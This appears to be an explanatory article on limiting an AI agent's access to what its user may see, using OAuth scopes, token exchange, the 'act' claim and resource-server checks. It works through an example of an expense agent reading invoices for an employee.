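# Limiting an AI agent to what its user may access, and how the resource server can check it

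## What does it mean to bind an agent's access to its user's?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching a database, sending an email or approving a payment, and then carries them out on other systems. It needs credentials to do this, and those credentials often allow more than the person instructing it is permitted to do. Binding the agent's access to its user's means ensuring that, while the agent works for a given person, it cannot get anything from a system that the system would deny that person directly. This problem and most of the methods now used to address it predate AI agents.

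Suppose Maya works at a company whose invoice system holds 10,000 invoices. She may read the 400 from her own department and approve payments up to $5,000. Her entitlements are these permissions as the invoice system records them. She asks the company's expense agent to match receipts to invoices and pay what is due. If the agent can open invoice 7,312, which belongs to the legal department, Maya can in effect read it too by asking the agent.

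### One ordinary request

Many web services handle this kind of access with OAuth, a standard whose version 2.0 appears in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012). Before OAuth, people gave outside applications their passwords. Each application had to store the password and could do everything the user could. The user could shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too. Under OAuth, the application gets its own credential, an access token, which is limited in what it can be used for and how long it lasts. In Hardt's example, a printing service fetches a user's pictures from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

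In this example, Maya is the user, and the agent is what OAuth calls the client, the application that makes requests on someone's behalf. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper for the OpenID Foundation, also treats agents as clients, because their requests to outside systems look much like any other client's. The invoice system is the resource server, which holds the data and accepts or refuses each request. An authorization server issues the access tokens and sets what access each token allows. The company's identity provider signs employees in and confirms their identity to other services.

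A request then goes like this:

1. The agent sends Maya's browser to the authorization server, along with its own identifier, the kind of access it wants (say `invoices.read`) and an address to come back to.
2. Maya signs in through the identity provider. The authorization server asks whether she agrees to the access, or relies on approval that the company has set up some other way. The agent never handles her password.
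3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the agent with a single-use code. Hardt recommends that the code last ten minutes at most.
4. The agent trades the code for an access token, proving its own identity as it does so.
5. The agent presents the token to the invoice system and asks for invoice 212.
6. The invoice system checks the token and returns the invoice.

Step 6 is the weak point. Hardt requires the resource server to check that the token is valid, that it has not expired and that its scope (the `invoices.read` part) covers the requested resource. Hardt does not specify how the server does this, and lists no separate check on whether Maya herself may see invoice 212. The omission hardly matters for the photo site, because all the pictures belong to the person who gave permission. But the invoices belong to the company, and Maya may see only some of them. A server that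 took `invoices.read` to cover every invoice, and checked nothing else, would return invoice 7,312 as well as invoice 212.

### Why a scope is not an entitlement

A scope is a label in a token that limits what the token may be used for. Hardt's specification defines the format (case-sensitive strings separated by spaces) and leaves the meaning of each scope to whoever runs the authorization server. For example, `invoices.read` allows a token to be used for reading invoices but not for paying them, and it doesn't specify which invoices.

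Vittorio Bertocci's *On The Nature of OAuth2's Scopes* (Auth0, 2018) shows an application using a token with the scope `Mail.Read` to list the signed-in user's messages. If the application sends the same token but changes the address in the request to a colleague's mailbox, the server refuses the request. "Mail" in `Mail.Read` refers to a type of resource rather than any particular inbox, so the server has to combine the scope with the user's identity, which is elsewhere in the token, and the mailbox in the request.

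A scope is meant to narrow what an application can do for a user, never to let it do more than the user could. Bertocci concludes that scopes always work this way, but they do so only if the resource server also checks what the user may access, as Microsoft's mail service did in the example. A server that skips this check could treat `Mail.Read` as permission to read all mail.

Writing the entitlements into the scopes, for example by issuing Maya's agent a token for `invoices.212.read`, would require the authorization server to keep track of every document and every change in who may see it. Bertocci grants that this is technically possible, but even mid-sized businesses can have millions of documents. A program that draws thumbnails for one folder would need a separate token for each file or one enormous token. He points out that Unix and Windows don't do this even on a private network.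 Instead, the system checks each file's own access policy when someone opens the file.

As a middle course, a token can carry some of what Maya is entitled to. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci, 2021), a standard for the contents of tokens, provides optional fields for a user's roles, groups and entitlements, separate from the scope field. The authorization server can fill these fields only with the information it has.

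### Three ways to connect the agent

How much the invoice system can do about any of this depends on whose name reaches it. The company has roughly three options.

| How the agent connects | Name on the request | Can the invoice system apply Maya's entitlements? | Can it tell the agent from Maya? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared service account | The agent's | No | It cannot tell that Maya is involved |
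| Copy of Maya's own token | Maya's | Yes | No |
| Token naming both | Maya's and the agent's | Yes | Yes |

A service account is an account that belongs to a piece of software rather than to a person. The company creates one for the expense agent and lets it read all 10,000 invoices, because some employee will need each of them. OAuth supports this through the client credentials grant, in which the agent authenticates as itself and gets a token with no user involved. Under Bertocci's token standard, the field that would normally identify the user should then identify the application. The invoice system can identify the expense agent as the caller, but not whether it is calling for Maya, for the finance director or for nobody. The agent could add Maya's name to its request, but the invoice system couldn't verify it, so the agent itself has to enforce any limit on what Maya gets. South expects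 that companies will mostly settle, in the near term, on an "enhanced" service account, whose token also lists the agent's model, provider and version. These details are useful information about the agent, but they don't help the invoice system find Maya's 400 invoices.

Alternatively, Maya could give the agent a copy of the token that her own invoice app uses. Letting the agent drive her logged-in browser has much the same effect. The invoice system now has a name it can look up, and if it checks her entitlements, it will refuse invoice 7,312. This keeps the agent within Maya's permissions, but the agent passes for Maya, which is why the arrangement is usually called impersonation. It has the same problems as sharing her password, on a smaller scale. Hardt states that the specification gives a resource server no way to ensure that a token came from the client that originally received it,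 although later extensions can tie a token to one holder. If a $4,800 payment goes through at three in the morning, the log shows Maya approving it, whether she did or the agent did. South describes such logs as common today. The company also can't restrict the agent to less than Maya's token allows, and to cut the agent off, someone has to cancel the token that Maya is using herself.

With delegation, the token names Maya as the person who granted the authority and the expense agent as the one using it. South wants this to replace impersonation. The invoice system can then look up Maya's entitlements, log both names, and hold the agent to a lower limit of its own, such as payments up to $500. How to combine the two sets of limits is a separate question. An ordinary OAuth token can already identify both the user and the software, since the sample in Bertocci's standard has one field for the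 user and another for the client application. South objects that a client identifier alone gives little information and doesn't distinguish an agent from any other software.

But putting two names in a token doesn't restrict access by itself. A server that checks the scope but ignores the names will return invoice 7,312 to a properly delegated agent.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, gives the classic account of what goes wrong with the service account. It describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics and where the company kept its billing file. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system let the compiler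 overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write there. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user and itself, and had no way to specify which authority to use for a given file. A check for the billing file's name would have missed the other sensitive files in the directory. The staff added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two.

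The expense agent with a service account has the same problem as the compiler. Maya types "summarise invoice 7,312", the agent passes the number along, and the invoice system allows the request because the agent may read that invoice. The agent's case is arguably worse, because the compiler at least got the file name straight from the user. The invoice number might come from Maya, from a mistaken guess by the model or from the text of an email that the agent was reading. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who sets a task, the model that picks the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. It argues that a valid token does not settle whether the agent has authority for the specific request.

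The confused deputy problem arises from what security researchers call ambient authority. A program with ambient authority needs only to name an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on the program's identity. The invoice number 7,312 grants no permission, since anyone can type it. The permission comes from the agent's standing identity, which accompanies every request, whatever prompted it. Hardy favours using capabilities instead. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and authorises its use. A user of the compiler would hand over a capability for the output file. Someone with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over, so the accident could not happen. Access tokens fall between the two designs. Whoever holds a token can use it, as with a capability, but it covers a whole class of requests,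 and the invoice number is still sent separately as a plain name. So even with a copy of Maya's token, the agent has ambient authority over her 400 invoices, though not over the other 9,600.

### Where MCP fits

Many agents now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Developers expose their data through an MCP server, and AI applications connect to it as MCP clients (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all from between November 2024 and February 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 ran at 98 times their January level. In the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a protected MCP server acts as the OAuth resource server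 and the MCP client as the OAuth client.

The word "protected" matters because a draft of the Model Context Protocol specification makes authorization optional. It directs servers that communicate over a program's standard input and output, rather than over the web, to take their credentials from the local environment. MCP's authorization rules also cover only the step from client to server. If the company's MCP server just passes requests on to the invoice database, it still has to log in to that database, and South notes that this often relies on custom implementations. The choice between a service account, Maya's own token and a token naming both Maya and her agent then comes up again, where neither of them can see it. The MCP server might receive a valid token that names them both, then query the database as an administrator who can read all 10,000 invoices.

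## How much of the user's access should the agent get?

Once the invoice system has established that the expense agent is working for Maya, it needs a rule for combining her permissions with the agent's. The agent could inherit all of Maya's permissions, or it could have fixed permissions that apply whoever it is working for. GitHub and Microsoft use a narrower rule, under which software acting for a user can do only what the user and the software are both allowed to do.

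### Full inheritance and agent-only permissions

Under full inheritance, the invoice system treats a request from Maya's agent like one from Maya. As with a copy of her token, this restricts the agent to her 400 invoices and her $5,000 limit. It needs no new policy, because the company has already decided what Maya may do. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call this full delegation and equate it with impersonation. The invoice system may know that an agent is involved, but it allows the same actions either way.

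But the company chose those permissions for Maya. It lets her approve a $5,000 payment because it trusts her to notice a suspicious invoice, and it may not trust a language model with the same amount. Her account probably also gives access to her email and payroll records, which the agent doesn't need to match receipts.

With agent-only permissions, the company has to pick one set of permissions for everyone the agent serves. If the set covers all 10,000 invoices, Maya can read the legal department's invoices by asking the agent. To be safe, the set can include only what every user may see. If the agent also works for Tom, who may read 350 invoices, 50 of which are among Maya's 400, the largest safe set is those 50, which is too few for either of them to get much done. If the agent also serves a colleague whose invoices don't overlap with theirs, the safe set is empty. Because the safe set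 is so often useless, companies that use agent-only permissions will tend to choose one that is too wide.

Sharing an identity among several agents further widens what each one can access. In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building agents, all the unpublished agents in a project share one identity, so a role that one of them needs is available to the rest. Microsoft advises developers to treat that identity as having a broader "blast radius", and to publish an agent that needs tighter control so that it gets its own identity. However, a published agent that uses only its own permissions still can't distinguish Maya's 400 invoices from Tom's 350.

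### The intersection rule

The alternative is to work out the agent's access afresh for each user:

> effective access at time *t* = the user's entitlements at *t* ∩ the ceiling set for the agent ∩ what the user granted

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the agent gets a permission only if it is in all three sets. A permission here is an action on a particular resource, such as reading invoice 212. The ceiling is the most the company will let this agent do for anyone. The grant is what Maya has agreed to let the agent do for her, usually expressed as scopes.

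Suppose the ceiling allows the agent to read every invoice and to approve payments up to $500, and Maya grants it `invoices.read`.

| Set | Invoices to read | Largest payment to approve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya's entitlements | 400 | $5,000 |
| The agent's ceiling | 10,000 | $500 |
| Maya's grant of `invoices.read` | 10,000 | None |
| All three combined | 400 | None |

A server that checks only the scope granted to the agent exposes 10,000 invoices, 9,600 more than it should. Checking the agent's ceiling as well would make no difference, because the ceiling also covers all 10,000. Only Maya's entitlements reduce the number to 400.

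If Maya also grants `invoices.pay`, the agent can approve payments from her department up to $500. The intersection of several limits on amounts is the lowest one. The agent can pay a $450 courier bill, but it has to leave a $4,800 bill for Maya, who is allowed to approve it.

The checks give the same result in any order, so one server can apply the grant and another can apply Maya's entitlements, as long as both checks happen before the data leaves. Adding a check can only shrink the result, so a ceiling set too high can't expose more than Maya's own 400 invoices as long as the check on her entitlements works.

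Maya's entitlements and the ceiling are both needed. Surapani and colleagues note that a user may ask for something the agent's operator prohibits, and that an operator may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use. The time *t* is there because entitlements change. If Maya moves to another department in June, a grant she made in March shouldn't preserve her access to the old department's invoices. The grant can change too. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, users can edit a token's scopes after approving them.

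Recent work on agents uses much the same elements. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, define a task grant as part of the user's authority, delegated under stated conditions and within the organisation's policy. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) includes "Delegation only attenuates" among its ten principles, meaning that authority may narrow but never widen as one party passes it to another. Ibrahim and Li's graph of relationships between users, agents and resources also produces an intersection, though they divide the conditions differently.

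There is less agreement on how narrow the grant should be. Maya's `invoices.read` lets the agent read 400 invoices, though the receipts on her desk might match only 12. *Access Control for Agentic AI* argues that grants should fit the task rather than the tool, which would mean giving access to only those 12. But the agent may have to look through many invoices to find them. Zhou and Zhang describe this as a general difficulty, since the agent's plan is often incomplete when the user hands over authority. Asking Maya about each invoice would solve this in theory, but people who see too many prompts stop reading them. For this job, a reasonable compromise is to let the agent read all of Maya's invoices but make the grant for payments much narrower.

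### "Agent for user" as a principal

Computer scientists worked on combining two parties' authority long before AI agents. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues described a system that they had built at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). In their main example, a user logs in to a workstation, and a program on the workstation sends a request to a server on another machine. The server has to decide whose request it is.

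In their theory, a principal is anything that can be the source of a request, such as a person, a machine or a program. Principals can also combine into compound principals, such as "B for A", which stands for B making a request with authority that A has delegated to it. In Maya's case this would be "expense-agent for Maya", a separate principal that can have different permissions from either Maya or the expense agent.

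*A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) gives a fuller account of this logic. It distinguishes "B for A" from a weaker principal, "B quoting A", where B reports that A wants something but may have no proof that A delegated anything. An expense agent that logs in with a service account and writes Maya's name into its request is only quoting her. To become "expense-agent for Maya", the agent needs a delegation from her and must then accept it. Lampson and colleagues require this explicit acceptance because the delegate adds its own authority to the request, and "should not do this accidentally". Hardy's compiler accidentally used its own authority in this way when it wrote to a file that a user had named.

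An access control list can then name the compound principal. Each object has such a list, which sets out who may perform which operations on it. The list for invoice 212 might contain this entry:

`expense-agent for Maya: read`

Writing an entry for every pair of agent and employee would be tedious, so the entries can use groups:

`approved-agents for travel-department: read`

The server compares the request with the entry one position at a time. The expense agent must belong to `approved-agents`, and Maya must belong to `travel-department`. Abadi and colleagues' algorithm also requires the request and the entry to have the same number of principals joined by "for", so an entry that names Maya alone doesn't admit her agent. In contrast to full inheritance, an agent gets no access until somebody writes an entry for agents.

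The theory can also express Maya's grant. A principal can take on a role to reduce its own powers, and Abadi and colleagues prefer to limit delegations this way. Maya could delegate as "Maya as invoice-reader", and the server would refuse her agent's payments if the entries for payments didn't include that role. Digital's US patent on the lists, *Compound principals in access control lists* (Abadi, Goldstein and Lampson, 1994), bases a principal's access rights on the rights delegated to it.

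But compound principals don't guarantee an intersection. The theory lets an administrator put "expense-agent for Maya" on the list for invoice 7,312, even though Maya can't open that invoice herself. Abadi and colleagues wanted this flexibility. In one of their examples, a file server refuses to let a workstation known to be malicious read a user's files, even though the user has logged in to that workstation. In another, the server lets a machine read a program file that the user may run but not read, because the machine is trusted to run the program without showing her its contents. The user and machine together have less access than the user alone in the first case and more in the second. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention".

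The intersection rule is one such policy. Administrators could implement it by listing the pair only on invoices where Maya herself is listed and the agent's ceiling allows access. But they would have to update the pair's entries whenever her permissions changed, so it is usually simpler to store her entitlements and the agent's ceiling separately and combine them when needed.

### How GitHub and Microsoft state the rule

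GitHub, which hosts software projects, sets three limits on an app that acts for a user. The app can reach a repository (a project's store of code) only if the user can, even if an administrator has installed the app on that repository. It also needs permission for the type of data it wants, and somebody must have installed it on the account that owns the repository. The first limit corresponds to the user's entitlements and the other two to the ceiling. The user must also authorise the app before it can act for her, and this authorisation is the grant. As GitHub puts it, "A token cannot grant additional access capabilities to a user." GitHub's audit log lists the user as the actor but records that the request came through an app's token.

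GitHub's older OAuth apps also follow the intersection rule. Their scopes "do not grant any additional permission beyond that which the user already has", according to GitHub. But the `repo` scope covers reading and writing code in both public and private repositories, and GitHub lists no read-only scope for private code. An agent that only needs to read one private repository would therefore get write access to every repository its user can write to. This satisfies the intersection rule but is close to full inheritance for code. GitHub recommends its newer apps partly because their permissions are finer.

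Microsoft distinguishes delegated permissions, which an application uses on behalf of a signed-in user, from application permissions, which it uses on its own. The same name can refer to either kind. For example, `Files.Read.All` lets an application read the files its current user can access if it is granted as a delegated permission, but any file in the organisation if it is granted as an application permission. In general, only an administrator or an owner of the service can approve the application permission. If Maya's invoices were files in Microsoft's cloud, an agent with the delegated permission could read 400 of them, while an agent with the application permission could read all 10,000.

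Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses "effective permission" to mean the overlap between what the user may do and what the application may do. In its example, an administrator gives an application the delegated permission `User.ReadWrite.All`, which covers updating every employee's profile. An ordinary employee who opens the application still can't edit a colleague's profile, because the administrator's grant doesn't expand the employee's own rights.

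Microsoft has extended this split to AI agents, calling the two cases delegated access and autonomous access. When an agent works for a signed-in user, the platform exchanges the user's token for one that carries both the agent's identity and the user's delegated permissions. When no user is involved, the agent uses the roles that administrators have assigned to it.

Both companies are describing services they run themselves, where they hold the records of who may see what. A customer can't tell from either statement whether some other invoice system follows the same rule.

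### Where the rule seems too strict

Some agents serve a whole team. If Maya and Tom share a chat channel with the expense agent, it isn't obvious whose entitlements should apply to it. Microsoft offers an "agent's user account" for agents that function as digital workers, and a company could give that account the same access as a new team member. This works if everyone in the channel already has that access. Otherwise, some members could use the agent to reach resources that only others may access.

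The intersection rule can handle a team if the agent keeps track of who asked and who will see the answer. A private reply to Maya can draw on her 400 invoices, but a reply in the shared channel can draw only on the 50 that both she and Tom may read. Treating the agent simply as acting for the two of them jointly would be a mistake. In the calculus of Abadi and colleagues, such an agent has the standing of both "agent for Maya" and "agent for Tom", so it could open anything that either principal may open, which might be as many as 700 invoices. That makes sense when both people have authorised the request, but not when one of them is merely reading the answer.

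Background jobs are a more common reason to give an agent its own permissions. Microsoft recommends this for scheduled tasks, monitoring and processing without user interaction. But an agent that runs a job while Maya is asleep may still be acting on her behalf. The formula requires the invoice system to look up her entitlements when the job runs, and she doesn't have to be present for that.

Keeping the delegation valid is harder. In the system Lampson and colleagues built, a delegation lasted about 30 minutes before it needed renewal, and a workstation could no longer renew it once the user logged out. For long-running jobs, they suggested a separate, highly available service to keep renewing the credentials the user had chosen. They hadn't worked out the details, and called it "a tricky exercise in balancing the demands of convenience, availability, and security".

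If Maya leaves the company, her entitlements disappear and her jobs stop. That is right for a weekly summary of her own invoices, but not for the month-end accounts, which the company needs no matter who scheduled them. A job like this belongs to the company, so it is reasonable to run it under the agent's own permissions, with a role that covers only what the job needs. No user's entitlements then limit the job while it runs, but the company still has to restrict who can direct it and who can read the results. Otherwise, Maya could get around her own permissions again by adding invoice 7,312 to the nightly list and opening the report in the morning.

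The most difficult exception is a task that needs access the user lacks. Before paying a bill, Maya's agent should check whether another department has already paid it. That means searching all 10,000 invoices, but the intersection rule allows it to search only 400. Giving a program more access than its user has respectable precedents. Hardy's compiler had to keep usage statistics in a directory its users weren't supposed to write to, and Lampson and colleagues mention a database system that combines its own authority with the user's to reach the files where it stores the data.

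The company doesn't have to give the extra authority to the agent, though. It could build a small duplicate-checking service that takes a supplier's name and a bill number, searches every invoice and returns only yes or no. It would then add this service to Maya's entitlements, and her agent could call it under the ordinary rule. The trusted machine that reads execute-only files was an acceptable exception because the server's owner believed it wouldn't reveal them. That kind of trust is much better justified for a fixed program with two possible answers than for a language model that reads emails from strangers and writes its own replies. Maya could still guess bill numbers to learn which law firms the legal department pays, so the service might need a query limit.

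If Maya needs the contents of invoice 7,312, someone else has to decide whether she can have them. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that permits a sensitive operation or expands the agent's grant. Maya's own approval can expand only the grant, and she would still have no entitlement to the legal department's invoices. A manager in the legal department could give her access to that one invoice, perhaps for a day. The invoice system would record that access as an entitlement, and her agent could then read the invoice without an exception to the rule.

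## How does a resource server know for whom an agent is acting?

To apply the intersection rule, the invoice system needs an identifier it can match to Maya's account, to look up her 400 invoices. It also needs the agent's identity, to find the agent's ceiling, and a scope that shows what Maya granted. And it needs evidence that this information comes from an authorization server it trusts, because anyone can write Maya's name in a request.

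An access token can supply all of this. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which consist of named fields, called claims, and a digital signature from the issuer. Others are opaque strings, so the resource server has to ask the authorization server for the information associated with them, a procedure that OAuth calls introspection.

### One request, two possible tokens

Suppose the expense agent wants to open invoice 212 for Maya. If it uses a copy of the token from her own invoice app, the decoded claims might look like this:

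```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com",
  "sub": "maya-4471",
  "client_id": "invoice-app",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796464800
}
```

This is impersonation. The token identifies Maya and her usual app, and contains no sign of an agent. With delegation, the token has an extra claim, `act`, which is short for "actor":

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
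  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com",
  "sub": "maya-4471",
  "client_id": "assistant-app",
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796464800,
  "act": { "sub": "expense-agent" }
}
```

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define the `act` claim in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 8693. They point out that an impersonation token can still have a narrow scope, a short life or a limit of one use, so it isn't necessarily more powerful than a delegation token, which carries the `act` claim.

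| Claim | Meaning | Value in the delegation token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `sub` | The person whose authority the agent is using | Maya |
| `client_id` | The registered application that requested the token | The company's assistant app |
| `act` | The party now acting for that person | The expense agent |
| `may_act` | A party that is allowed to become the actor | Not present |
| `aud` | The server that should accept the token (its audience) | The invoice system |
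| `scope` | The kinds of use that the token allows | Reading invoices |

The `client_id` and `act` claims differ here because the assistant app runs several agents. If the company also runs a travel agent in that app, both agents' tokens will have the same `client_id`. The invoice system then needs the `act` claim to apply a $500 payment limit to the expense agent and a different limit to the travel agent.

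Maya's own token could contain a `may_act` claim naming the expense agent. Before issuing the agent a token for Maya, the authorization server could use this claim to decide whether the agent may have one. The claim shows only that the agent is eligible to act for her. If the invoice system took it as evidence of delegation, it would attribute Maya's own requests to the agent.

### What the token exchange standard leaves open

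An agent can get the second token through token exchange. It sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents Maya, and can add an actor token, which represents the agent. The authorization server validates them and returns a new token for use at the invoice system.

The agent must send the subject token, but the actor token, target server and scope are optional. Without an actor token, the agent can get a token only for impersonation, not delegation. If it sends both tokens, Jones and colleagues still let the authorization server decide whether the new token will name both the user and the agent. They also let each deployment decide whether the agent has to authenticate, but warn that without authentication anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

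The standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one. Jones and colleagues mention narrower scopes as a possibility, and suggest using scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse. But in their two examples that show the decoded tokens before and after an exchange, the scopes stay the same. One exchange starts and ends with `orders profile history`, the other with `status feed`. The standard also doesn't forbid a wider scope. An authorization server could take Maya's `invoices.read` token and return one that also includes `invoices.pay` if its own policy allowed this, so only that policy can guarantee that the new token is narrower.

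When an agent lists several scopes and several target servers in one request, it is asking for every scope at every server. For example, if it lists `read` and `pay` for both the invoice system and the travel system, it is asking for four kinds of access. Jones and colleagues advise agents to limit such requests, partly because an authorization server is more likely to refuse a broad one.

Some requests pass through more than one agent. If Maya's travel agent hands her receipts to the expense agent, the token can record both by putting one `act` claim inside another:

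```json
"act": {
  "sub": "expense-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
}
```

The outer claim identifies the current actor, the expense agent making the request. Jones and colleagues allow the invoice system to base access decisions only on the current actor and the token's top-level claims. They treat earlier actors as history, for information only.

One good reason for this rule is that the travel agent isn't making the request, and the invoice system has only the issuer's record that it took part, with no proof from the travel agent itself. Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard has no interoperable rules for preserving or validating the chain. If the company hasn't approved the travel agent, the authorization server should refuse to exchange the travel agent's token when the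 expense agent presents it, since the travel agent is still the current actor at that point.

### Checking the token

The invoice system shouldn't rely on the names in a token until it has checked the token itself. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, starts with the signature, issuer, audience and dates, followed by proof that the sender owns the token. If the invoice system serves several companies, it also has to find the right company's data, and then Maya's account within it. The full sequence is:

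1. Verify the signature. The invoice system uses the issuer's public key, which it should get from a source it already trusts and not from an address that the token supplies. If it skips this check, anyone can change `maya-4471` to the finance director's identifier.

2. Check the issuer. A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the token. An attacker can set up an authorization server and sign tokens for "Maya" with a perfectly good key, so the invoice system should accept only issuers on its own list.

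3. Check the audience. Suppose the agent also sends a token to an outside hotel-booking tool, and both services have a scope called `read`. If the invoice system ignores `aud`, whoever runs the booking tool can use that token to read Maya's invoices.

4. Check the expiry time. Without this check, a token from last year's log file would still work. In the examples of Jones and colleagues, tokens last between a minute and an hour. The new token's expiry matters because token exchange doesn't link it closely to the old one. If the company cancels Maya's original token, the agent's token may keep working until it expires.

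5. Check that the sender owns the token. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares to cash, because whoever has one can spend it. An authorization server can instead tie a token to a cryptographic key, and the agent then has to prove with each request that it holds that key. If the invoice system doesn't check the proof, a thief with a copy of the token can pass as the expense agent.

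6. Find the tenant. A cloud invoice system may keep each customer company's data in a separate area, called a tenant. It should work out the tenant from the verified token, for example from the issuer. If it relies on an account number in the request, Maya's genuine token could open another company's invoices.

7. Match the user to a local account. The invoice system stores Maya's entitlements under its own account for her, so it has to find the account that corresponds to `maya-4471`. It should match the issuer and the identifier together, because another issuer might have its own `maya-4471`. Email addresses are riskier, since a company can reassign Maya's address after she leaves, and the new owner would then get her access. If no account matches, the invoice system should refuse the request. Falling back on a shared account would bring back the problems of the service account.

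The proof in step 5 works only if the token identifies the key. In OAuth's method for this, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the token contains a fingerprint of the key. If an agent sends a DPoP proof with a token that has no such fingerprint, McGuinness requires the resource server to treat the token as a bearer token. Anyone who stole such a token could create a new key and use it to produce a proof.

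The account match in step 7 can conflict with privacy. Jones and colleagues note that deployments may minimise personal data by using a pseudonymous or even anonymous user in the token. A pseudonym works if the invoice system can link it to Maya's account, but the system can't look up personal entitlements for an anonymous user. When a service inside a company reissues a token for internal use, McGuinness allows it to translate the user's identifier into another naming system only if a trusted mapping shows that both identifiers belong to the same person.

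For an opaque token, the invoice system gets the claims from the authorization server instead of reading them from the token. McGuinness requires the server's response to include the user, the actor and the scope. If the response left out the actor, a delegated request would look like one from Maya herself.

A request for invoice 7,312 can pass all seven checks even if Maya isn't entitled to read that invoice. The token is genuine, the sender is the expense agent, and Maya let it read invoices for her. But the claims only show who is acting for whom, so the invoice system still has to look up which invoices Maya may read.

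In McGuinness's procedure, the resource server checks the user's permission and then checks whether this agent may carry out the operation for this user. It checks the user's permission the same way it would for a non-delegated token. An invoice system that looks up Maya's entitlements when she uses her own app will therefore also look them up when the agent acts for her, but a system that checks only scopes won't.

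If the user passes but the agent fails, the resource server should return the error `actor_unauthorized`. McGuinness forbids using the existing error `insufficient_scope` for this, because it implies that the client should try again with a broader scope. A broader scope wouldn't help an agent that the company hasn't approved, and retrying might give that agent a more powerful token.

### Getting Maya's consent to a particular agent

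Token exchange starts with a subject token for Maya, but the standard doesn't specify how the agent should get one or how Maya should approve this particular agent. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed adding the agent's name to the ordinary sign-in process. It treats the application and the agent as separate parties, like the assistant app and the expense agent here.

The assistant app sends Maya's browser to the authorization server with a new parameter, `requested_actor`, that identifies the expense agent. The authorization server can then show her a consent screen that names the app and the agent and lists the scopes they request. If she agrees, it issues a single-use code tied to Maya, the app and the agent. To redeem the code, the app must also send an actor token that authenticates the expense agent. The authorization server compares this agent with the one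 Maya approved, and if they match, it issues a token with `act` in it. It would refuse if the app tried to redeem the code for the travel agent.

This connects the agent's name in the token to a decision that Maya made, which `act` doesn't do by itself. The draft requires the user's consent, but it makes the consent screen optional and only recommends showing the agent's name there, so Maya might approve the scopes without noticing which agent will use them. The last version of Senarath and Dissanayaka's draft appeared in August 2025 and expired on 26 February 2026.

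### Where should the agent's name go?

McGuinness's Actor Profile describes how to represent the agent once it has permission. It keeps the `act` claim and adds an optional label for the kind of actor, such as an AI agent or a service account. If a resource server requires tokens to follow the profile, they must include the issuer of the identifier for every actor the server relies on, since two companies could each have an `expense-agent`. A resource server can also announce that it expects delegated requests to identify the actor this way.

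Under McGuinness's profile, a resource server that accepts a token as delegated must not ignore the `act` claim and treat the request as Maya's own. The profile recommends, but does not require, evaluating the user and agent together, and it leaves the policy for doing so to each deployment. It also lets a resource server use earlier actors in access decisions under its own local policy, which Jones and colleagues do not allow. A companion draft, McGuinness's *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs* (2026), would have each agent in a chain sign its own step.

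McGuinness published the first version of the Actor Profile as an individual proposal on 30 April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November 2026.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) sets out how to combine existing standards for agents without inventing a new protocol. Its six authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. The token identifies the agent in `client_id` and the user in `sub`. Resource servers "MUST" use these identifiers, along with the token's other claims, to decide whether to allow access. In IETF documents, a capitalised "MUST" marks an absolute requirement.

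This is the clearest statement in the three proposals that a resource server can't rely on the scope alone, but it doesn't require the intersection rule. An invoice system could use Maya's identifier only to confirm that she is an employee, then return every invoice. Kasselman and colleagues leave the policy out of their framework because it depends so much on the deployment.

The framework and the Actor Profile also differ on what counts as delegation. Suppose a token has Maya in `sub` and `expense-agent` in `client_id`, but no `act` claim. Under the framework, this token can represent the expense agent acting for Maya. Under the Actor Profile, a resource server must not infer delegation from `client_id`, so it would treat the token as non-delegated. If the server's policy applies the $500 limit only to delegated requests, the agent could approve payments up to Maya's own limit of $5,000.

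The framework's layout works well if every agent has its own client registration, and many existing tokens already contain both claims. McGuinness objects that several agents often share one registration, and that a request may pass through other services before it reaches the resource server. `act` is therefore the better choice for the company's assistant app.

### The state of the standards

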